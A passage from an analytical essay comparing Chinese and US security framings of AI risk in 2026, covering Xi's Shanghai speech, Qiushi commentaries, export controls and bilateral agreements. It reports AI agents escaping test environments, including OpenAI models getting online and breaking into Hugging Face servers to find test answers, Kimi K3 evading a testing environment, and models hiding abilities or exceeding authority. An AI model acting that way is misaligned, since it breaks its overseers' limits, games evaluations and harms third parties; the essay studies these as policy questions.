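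That phrase covers far less than the scenario in the frameworks. An agent that deletes the wrong files and can't be stopped for ten minutes is operationally out of control, but it doesn't threaten anyone's survival. The Chinese term 失控 can refer to either this kind of failure or the frameworks' scenario. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies center at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature. In general use, it can mean that a machine stops working as people want or that people lose the ability to manage it. A Chinese official who promises to prevent loss of control may therefore be promising only that people will be able to shut agents down.

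### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi Jinping himself raised the risk of losing control of AI on 17 July 2026, at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the English translation quoted by MIRI, he said that AI was advancing "at a staggering speed" and that countries had to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also asked governments to pay close attention to AI's "intrinsic and derivative" risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control.

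Xi organized the speech around four questions. He asked how people should live with machines that begin to think, how to guarantee safety when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit when the gap between countries is growing. He then made four proposals:

- pursue openness and shared benefits in order to drive innovation
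- strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI safe and controllable
- encourage inclusiveness and mutual learning between civilizations
- work together to improve global governance

Only the second is mainly about danger. The speech also shows how wording moves between levels of the Chinese system. TC260 used the categories "intrinsic" and "derivative" before Xi did. Two months after his speech, TC260 opened version 3.0 with a passage from it and copied his call for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response into its principle on loss of control. Two *Qiushi* texts contain almost the same passage. This repetition shows that Xi's language has become standard, but it shouldn't be counted as several independent expressions of concern.

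### The break-in at Hugging Face

A week after the speech, *Qiushi*'s website published Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?", 2026). The commentary is about an incident in July, when AI agents from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It begins by saying that something people had long worried about had finally happened.

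Zhong said OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, on their ability to find and exploit security flaws. The researchers had relaxed some safety restrictions but had not given the models direct internet access. The models got online anyway, worked out that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and found a way into its servers. Zhong compared this to a student climbing out of an exam hall to search the teacher's office for the answers.

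Zhong's explanation would be familiar to Western AI safety researchers. It uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and uses up the Earth to do so. The AI removes whatever stands in the way of its goal, but without malice. Zhong concluded that checking each of a model's outputs is not enough, because hundreds or thousands of small operations can add up to a course of action that nobody designed.

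Zhong also reported some disagreement about the risk. Geoffrey Hinton had put the chance of a complete loss of control at 10% to 20%, while Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thought people who feared an AI takeover were projecting human behavior onto machines. Zhong sided with those who consider the risk real.

Zhong then criticized the European Union for regulating so strictly that it held back innovation, and the United States for letting the market lead and paying too little attention to safety. Zhong cited the break-in as proof of the American problem. This explanation is incomplete, because Chinese models have misbehaved too. The Straits Times reported that in August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government institute's testing environment. Competition between companies may well make such incidents more likely,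 but companies outside the United States compete too.

In the commentary, Zhong firmly opposed refusing to develop or use AI, and instead asked leading companies to be prudent and add guardrails. Zhong also called for clear limits on what agents may decide, records that let people trace agents' actions, and warnings about risk. The CAC had set out much the same kinds of duties in May.

### One sentence in *Qiushi*

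The stronger warning came on 16 November 2026 in Qing Yuan's essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), published in issue 22 of the journal itself. The essay is about the practical challenges of governing AI globally, and its first part covers four: the technology keeps changing, its risks cross borders, poor countries are falling behind, and societies disagree about ethics.

In the passage about cross-border risks, Qing Yuan first discussed deepfakes of politicians, AI-driven attacks on city water and power systems, and military algorithms whose errors could escalate a conflict. More alarmingly, Qing Yuan wrote, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Near the end of the passage, Qing Yuan added that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and major risks to human survival might even appear.

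Qing Yuan stated the signs of escape as fact, but the unexpected goals and the threat to survival only as possibilities. The translated phrase "intelligence explosion" usually means that AI rapidly builds ever more capable AI, but according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, some Chinese readers understand it more loosely as an "intelligence burst". The looser reading makes the mechanism vaguer but doesn't remove the threat to survival.

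Qing Yuan used the danger to argue for cooperation, writing in the next sentence that all these risks spread quickly across borders and that no country can manage them alone. The essay then moves on to inequality and does not return to extinction. It cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of the industry's venture capital.

The third part proposes fairly ordinary remedies. Qing Yuan wanted better tools for detecting risks, more safety testing, early warning and emergency response, and safety red lines that nobody may cross, though the essay does not list any. Governments, in Qing Yuan's view, should leave industry room to experiment and should not force one regulatory model on everyone. They should build trust by cooperating first on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings, public health, disaster relief and public services.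 The essay does not call for slowing AI development. It closes by urging readers to ride the "fine steed" of AI well, a more optimistic image than the "runaway wild horse" that China's UN ambassador had described in 2023.

Starting with easy subjects such as disaster relief is a reasonable way to build trust between rivals, but it may be too slow if the danger is as close as the essay implies. Qing Yuan acknowledged that geopolitical rivalry was blocking joint risk assessment and controls on military AI. The essay puts off joint risk assessment until relations improve, even though this is the part of the agenda that would most directly help governments find out whether frontier models are escaping human constraints.

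### How much the essay shows about policy

According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The same post raises the possibility that the passage reflects the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy. Both could be true, since Sheehan was describing the language, not what the government intends to do.

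*Qiushi*'s website repeated the sentence word for word on 27 November, in a shorter article drawn from the essay, and published the remedies separately the same day. This is good evidence that the sentence was deliberate, but it adds nothing to what is known about the leadership's view, because the journal was republishing its own essay.

Other texts connected with *Qiushi* treat AI risk differently. In April 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a signed article in the journal that listed six categories of threat to China, but loss of control over AI was not among them, according to Trivium China (2026). In June, the journal's website carried an essay by Yang Jianlei from another party publication, *Red Flag Manuscripts*. Yang described AI as a tool without independent consciousness and blamed panic about machines replacing humans on a poor understanding of the technology.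 If the party had a line on extinction, these texts would probably be more consistent.

The most likely explanation is that the party now permits its writers to discuss AI as a threat to human survival but does not require them to. Scholars and officials who want stricter rules can cite *Qiushi* in support. The essay is only half of an attempt at securitization because Qing Yuan, like Zhang Jun at the Security Council, named a threat to humanity but did not ask for exceptional measures.

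### What acting on the warning would require

A government that took the warning literally would need to know what models can do before anyone releases them. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, and one of the OpenAI models involved was unreleased, so rules for public products would have come too late. China has required security assessments of chatbots since 2023, but these focus on content and apply when a company offers a service to the public. Regulators would also need independent testers, reports of near misses and the power to halt a dangerous project.

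| What the warning would call for | What China has now |
|---|---|
| A way to stop an agent that misbehaves | The May 2026 guidelines require developers to improve detection, intervention, blocking and recovery. |
| Human authority over agents | The same guidelines give users the final say over an agent's decisions. |
| Independent testing of dangerous abilities | Developers may commission outside assessments. Framework 3.0 encourages third-party checks but is not binding. |
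| Oversight of development and internal tests | Framework 3.0 has guidance for developers. Evaluation methods for this stage are incomplete. |
| Limits on AI that improves itself | TC260 asks for attention and vigilance. |

China's requirements are strongest for stopping AI agents already in use and weakest in the laboratory, where a loss of control on the scale Qing Yuan described would most likely begin.

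Some Chinese experts have noticed this gap. In Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026), Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, wrote that recent incidents did not prove AI was generally out of control. But when CAICT tried to reproduce them, some frontier models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under certain test conditions. Hu acknowledged that China's methods for evaluating development, high-risk autonomous abilities and deployed systems still needed improvement.

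Hu asked for independent tests of highly autonomous models before release, new tests after major updates, and better reporting of incidents. Hu also proposed requiring people to confirm any agent action that involves money, important data or industrial equipment, and observed that an instruction not to go online is no substitute for disconnecting the network. Compulsory rules based on these proposals would be much better evidence of a policy shift than another essay proposing them.

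Industry leaders do not all feel the same urgency. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel the risks that worry American companies (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). Zhipu, whose chief executive signed the scientists' Beijing statement, wants its next model to be "fully self-training" (jacquesthibs). Zhipu could still respect the statement's red line on self-improvement if people approve and assist each step, but TC260's framework doesn't require the company to respect that line.

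## National security: where the Chinese and US framings differ and meet

The US government also treats advanced AI as a security matter, but its main policy documents are mostly about staying ahead of China. The security at stake in them is that of the United States, its armed forces and its allies. They list loss of control as one hazard among several.

### What the US government wants to protect

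In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. It argued that China used this technology to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Chips are convenient to control because few companies make the best ones, and developers need thousands of them to train a frontier model.

In his October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, President Biden told agencies to preserve the US lead, use AI in defense and intelligence, and treat competitors' spying on American AI companies as a top intelligence priority. He also told the US AI Safety Institute to test whether new models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or act maliciously on their own. This last concern is close to the one in the Chinese texts on loss of control, because a model that acts maliciously on its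 own is dangerous whoever built it.

The Trump administration's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) opens by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI. The administration wanted to enforce export controls on chips more strictly, close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment, and counter Chinese influence in international bodies that discuss AI rules. It also proposed research into controlling AI systems, partly because the armed forces cannot rely on systems that behave unpredictably.

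In 2026 Washington began restricting finished models as well as chips. Hu Dingkun's *谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？* (2026) ("Who is the real 'supervillain' of global AI?"), a commentary in China's state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on two models from the American company Anthropic, which for a time barred all foreign organizations and nationals from using them. Later that month OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had vetted. These restrictions applied to America's allies too, so rivalry with China alone doesn't easily explain them.

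American politicians and executives disagree about where the main danger lies. To show how politicized the subject had become in Washington, Hu Dingkun cites Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who called a Chinese lead the "biggest risk" in AI, ahead of safety and unemployment. *美前国防官员撰文炒作"中国AI威胁"* (2026), an article on the *Global Times* website, reports that in July nearly 200 founders of Silicon Valley startups wrote to Trump asking him not to cut off their access to Chinese models. It also reports the argument of Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that open models improve safety because outsiders can inspect them, and that a world relying on a single model would be extremely fragile. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in selling chips to as many developers as possible. Trump has been inconsistent. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to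 approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

### The charge of over-securitization

Chinese officials accuse the United States of *over-securitization* (泛安全化), by which they mean stretching "national security" to justify restricting others. In his Shanghai speech of July 2026, Xi Jinping himself criticized "overstretching the national security concept" in AI policy and said that no country should put its own security ahead of everyone else's, though he did not name the United States (Xi, 2026, *Full text: Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, official English text). He said this directly after calling for AI to be kept under human control, so he was presenting export controls as a safety problem as well as an economic grievance.

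Xinhua spelled out the connection two days later, writing that artificial technology barriers and the politicization of scientific cooperation would only widen gaps and increase risk. In his November essay in *Qiushi*, Qing Yuan repeated Xi's line and added a mechanism. He blamed "individual countries" for several rounds of export controls and for forming small clubs outside the UN, and wrote that the resulting distrust was holding up joint risk assessment, open-source sharing and limits on military AI. Together, these texts make roughly the following argument:

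1. The dangers of AI cross borders, so no country can contain them alone.
2. Containing them takes trust and joint work, including shared assessments of risk.
3. No country should make itself safer at the expense of others.
4. Export controls and exclusive groups benefit one side at the expense of others and destroy the trust that joint work needs.
5. They therefore make the world less safe, including for the countries that impose them.

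The Hugging Face break-in offers some support for this. According to The Straits Times, the company investigated how OpenAI's agents had got into its servers using GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. Access to foreign technology thus helped an American company defend itself. But the example concerns restrictions on what a model will do for its users, so it is little help in deciding whether China should have American chips. Open models also carry a risk, since anyone can modify them to remove their safeguards.

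The US case for controls also starts from the premise that AI risks cross borders. If a dangerous system built in one country can harm all the others, limiting who has the computing power to build one may be a safety measure. A lead over China would also give American developers time to slow down and test their models without falling behind. The Chinese scientists who signed the Beijing statement in 2024 accepted part of this logic, because they wanted access to global markets to depend on meeting safety standards. But their proposal relied on an international audit, whereas the United States decides for itself whom to restrict.

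The Chinese argument is weakest where it claims that export controls rule out cooperation. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc for four decades, and during that time Washington and Moscow negotiated several nuclear weapons treaties. Distrust can also be partly a choice, as when China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan, although the talks could have reduced a danger to both countries.

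The rule against gaining security at others' expense is also very demanding, because almost any military investment, including China's expansion of its nuclear arsenal, makes some neighbor feel less safe. In what political scientists call the *security dilemma*, one state arms itself for protection, its rival feels threatened and does the same, and both end up less secure. The dilemma is a good reason for restraint by China as well as the United States.

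China also has an interest in making the argument. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that bans on advanced chips were a bigger problem for his company than money. A government that wants those chips would object to the controls whether or not they affected safety. The argument may still be right, but China's interest in it is a reason to check whether China follows the same rule at home.

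### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay in *China Cyberspace*, the internet regulator's magazine. His ministry is China's main civilian intelligence agency. The financial news site JRJ's summary, *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), sets out six risks:

- **Political security.** Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumors cheaply and wage "cognitive war", which threatens China's political system and ideology.
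- **Cyberattacks.** Models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber can find software flaws in bulk and link them into attacks, putting critical infrastructure at risk.
- **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect secrets, while Chinese users type sensitive information into foreign products.
- **Unequal development.** Certain countries use their technological lead and the language of national security to keep others from catching up.
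- **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms and contaminated data can amplify bias, and nobody knows who is responsible for automated decisions.
- **Military conflict.** AI has moved from a supporting role to a key one, as in the US-Israeli war with Iran.

Loss of control is not one of the six, nor was it among the threats Chen listed in *Qiushi* in April. He came closest when he warned that flaws in "lobster" (OpenClaw), a popular open-source AI agent, could let outsiders take over a user's device. That danger comes from another person using the agent, whereas the TC260 framework published a day later describes agents that hide their abilities or refuse instructions.

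Chen treated AI as a matter of national security in almost exactly the sense that Xi had criticized in July. He also listed other countries' use of national security arguments as a threat to China's national security. These positions conflict less if China objects only to restricting other countries, not to using the concept broadly at home. China's 2015 National Security Law defines the term to include the regime, sovereignty, public welfare and sustainable economic development, and *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026), in the *People's Daily*, calls AI a key variable in national security. But China's own broad definition weakens its case when it criticizes other countries' definitions as too broad.

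Chen also did not want China to slow down. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, he called AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and treated innovation as the main driving force and security as the baseline. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, similarly argues that China's race for AI is inseparable from keeping the Communist Party in control.

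Chen fears the same kind of attack from American cyber models that Michael Sulmeyer, a former US assistant secretary of defense, fears from Chinese ones. Sulmeyer warned in *Foreign Affairs* in July 2026 that China would soon have a model as capable as Mythos and could use it against water, power and transport systems. In a response on the *Global Times* website, Wang Yiwei, a professor at Renmin University, compared the United States to a thief shouting "stop thief". He pointed to the US military's use of AI in Iran, but also conceded that China's open models create security risks that the country should face.

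### Who or what is under threat

The table compares the action plan and Chen's essay with the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and the *Qiushi* essay.

| Text | Referent object | Main source of danger |
|---|---|---|
| US action plan, July 2025 | The United States, its technological lead and its allies | China and other adversaries |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | People everywhere | Misuse of frontier AI, and systems that depart from human intent |
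| Chen's essay, September 2026 | The Chinese state, above all its political system | Hostile forces, foreign spies and American technology |
| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | Human survival, in its strongest passage | AI that develops unexpected goals |

Chen mentions humanity in his essay as the beneficiary of AI, repeating Xi's principle that countries should develop it for the well-being of all people. In the *Qiushi* essay, Qing Yuan also wrote about protecting more than one thing, giving more space to developing countries' right to catch up than to extinction.

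The difference between Chen and Qing Yuan probably reflects their jobs as well as their beliefs. Qing Yuan's essay on global governance has to explain why other countries should cooperate. Chen, as a security minister, has to protect the regime and catch spies, and has more direct influence over what the state does. A foreign government therefore can't assume that Chinese officials mean the safety of humanity when they use the word *anquan* about AI.

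### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026, three months after Xi's speech, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

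The ministry's reason is similar to one that Washington gives, and it is reasonable, because a country that takes the risk of AI-driven cyberattacks seriously should care who obtains the technology. The Chinese draft is milder than the American controls in some respects, particularly in its treatment of open-source software, and unlike the US chip rules it doesn't single out one country. Still, the draft is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the over-securitization charge. By drafting it, China accepted that a government may withhold AI technology on its own judgment, so the remaining disagreement is about how much to withhold, from whom and why.

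### The quarrel over slowing down

The same disagreement undermined the most prominent appeal for a slowdown. On 12 September 2026, a day before Chen's essay appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers worldwide to slow work on frontier AI. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports his prediction that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months if researchers did not agree to slow down. Amodei acknowledged that the slowdown would need China's cooperation. But he also wrote that the United States and other countries would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead in AI, and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

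Asked about the essay two days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Guo more likely meant fear of China than fear that AI could escape control, since Xi himself had warned about loss of control two months earlier.

Chinese state newspapers were harsher. The *Global Times* attacked Amodei's call as a "Cold War" tactic, according to The Straits Times. The *Beijing Daily* commentary *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) accuses America's "tech right" of serving up a Cold War script. It says Amodei's proposal, which appears to call for an end to destructive competition, quietly unmasked some members of the American technology industry.

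Hu Xijin, a former editor of the *Global Times*, gave a fuller version of the objection in *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026). He believed Amodei sincerely wanted to reduce the risk, and even called the danger of losing control of AI imminent. But he thought Amodei also wanted to turn the slowdown into a cage for Chinese AI. Hu objected to both the chip restrictions and Amodei's call for a crackdown on *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He argued that geopolitics still shapes AI far more than AI shapes geopolitics, so people should ask how Washington might use a slowdown.

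Judging by Hu's figures, the two proposals are hard to separate. He wrote that China had far less computing power than the leading American laboratories, but that its models were as good as theirs or only three to six months behind. If both countries paused while the chip controls stayed in place, the United States would keep its lead and its advantage in hardware. If Washington lifted the controls first, it would give up the lead that, in Amodei's view, protects the world from Chinese dominance. Each side would therefore want the other to make the first concession.

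The two governments might be able to negotiate a slowdown if both could verify it and it limited the largest training runs in both countries, whoever owned the chips. Amodei's critics in China did not propose such an arrangement, and Trump showed little interest in one. He played down calls for his administration to intervene, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Rao (2026) noted in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that China dismissed the American calls for a slowdown even though its security minister had just warned about AI's threat to the regime.

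### What the two governments have agreed

The two governments have nevertheless reached some agreements about AI, though their first official talks on the subject, in Geneva in May 2024, produced none. In their accounts of the talks, the US said its officials had raised China's misuse of AI, while China emphasized its objections to American restrictions.

Six months later, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this publicly, and the White House added that the leaders had stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The commitment required little change from the United States, because Biden's officials had written a similar rule for their own agencies a few weeks earlier. The commitment has no means of verification, and it sets no limit on how much a leader may rely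 on AI for warnings and advice before deciding. For example, an officer who has four minutes to accept or reject a machine's warning of an attack may be in control only formally.

In September 2026, the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents. If escaped agents from an American company had broken into a Chinese power grid instead of Hugging Face, Chen's ministry could easily have mistaken the intrusion for an attack by the US government, especially after naming American models as a threat. A quick explanation from Washington might prevent retaliation. But the channel only helps if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

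In Shenzhen in November 2026, the two countries reached an understanding about AI and military decisions. This subject is broader than the one in Lima, since most military decisions don't involve nuclear weapons, and it is harder to agree on in detail. In September, China's deputy UN ambassador, Sun Lei, had urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race, according to The Straits Times. But Chinese and American commanders both have an incentive to use it. Chen wrote in the same month that whoever could use algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely would gain the initiative on the battlefield.

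In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global rules for AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. A bilateral understanding is compatible with both positions because it gives Xi some of the coordination he asked for without creating an international body that Trump would have to accept.

All three agreements were made while the US chip controls were in force. This is the best evidence against the claim that the controls make safety cooperation impossible, but it is weaker evidence that they do no harm, because the agreements don't require either country to reveal much about its best models. Countries can talk about nuclear weapons or explain an accident without doing so, but the joint risk assessments that Qing Yuan wanted would require it.
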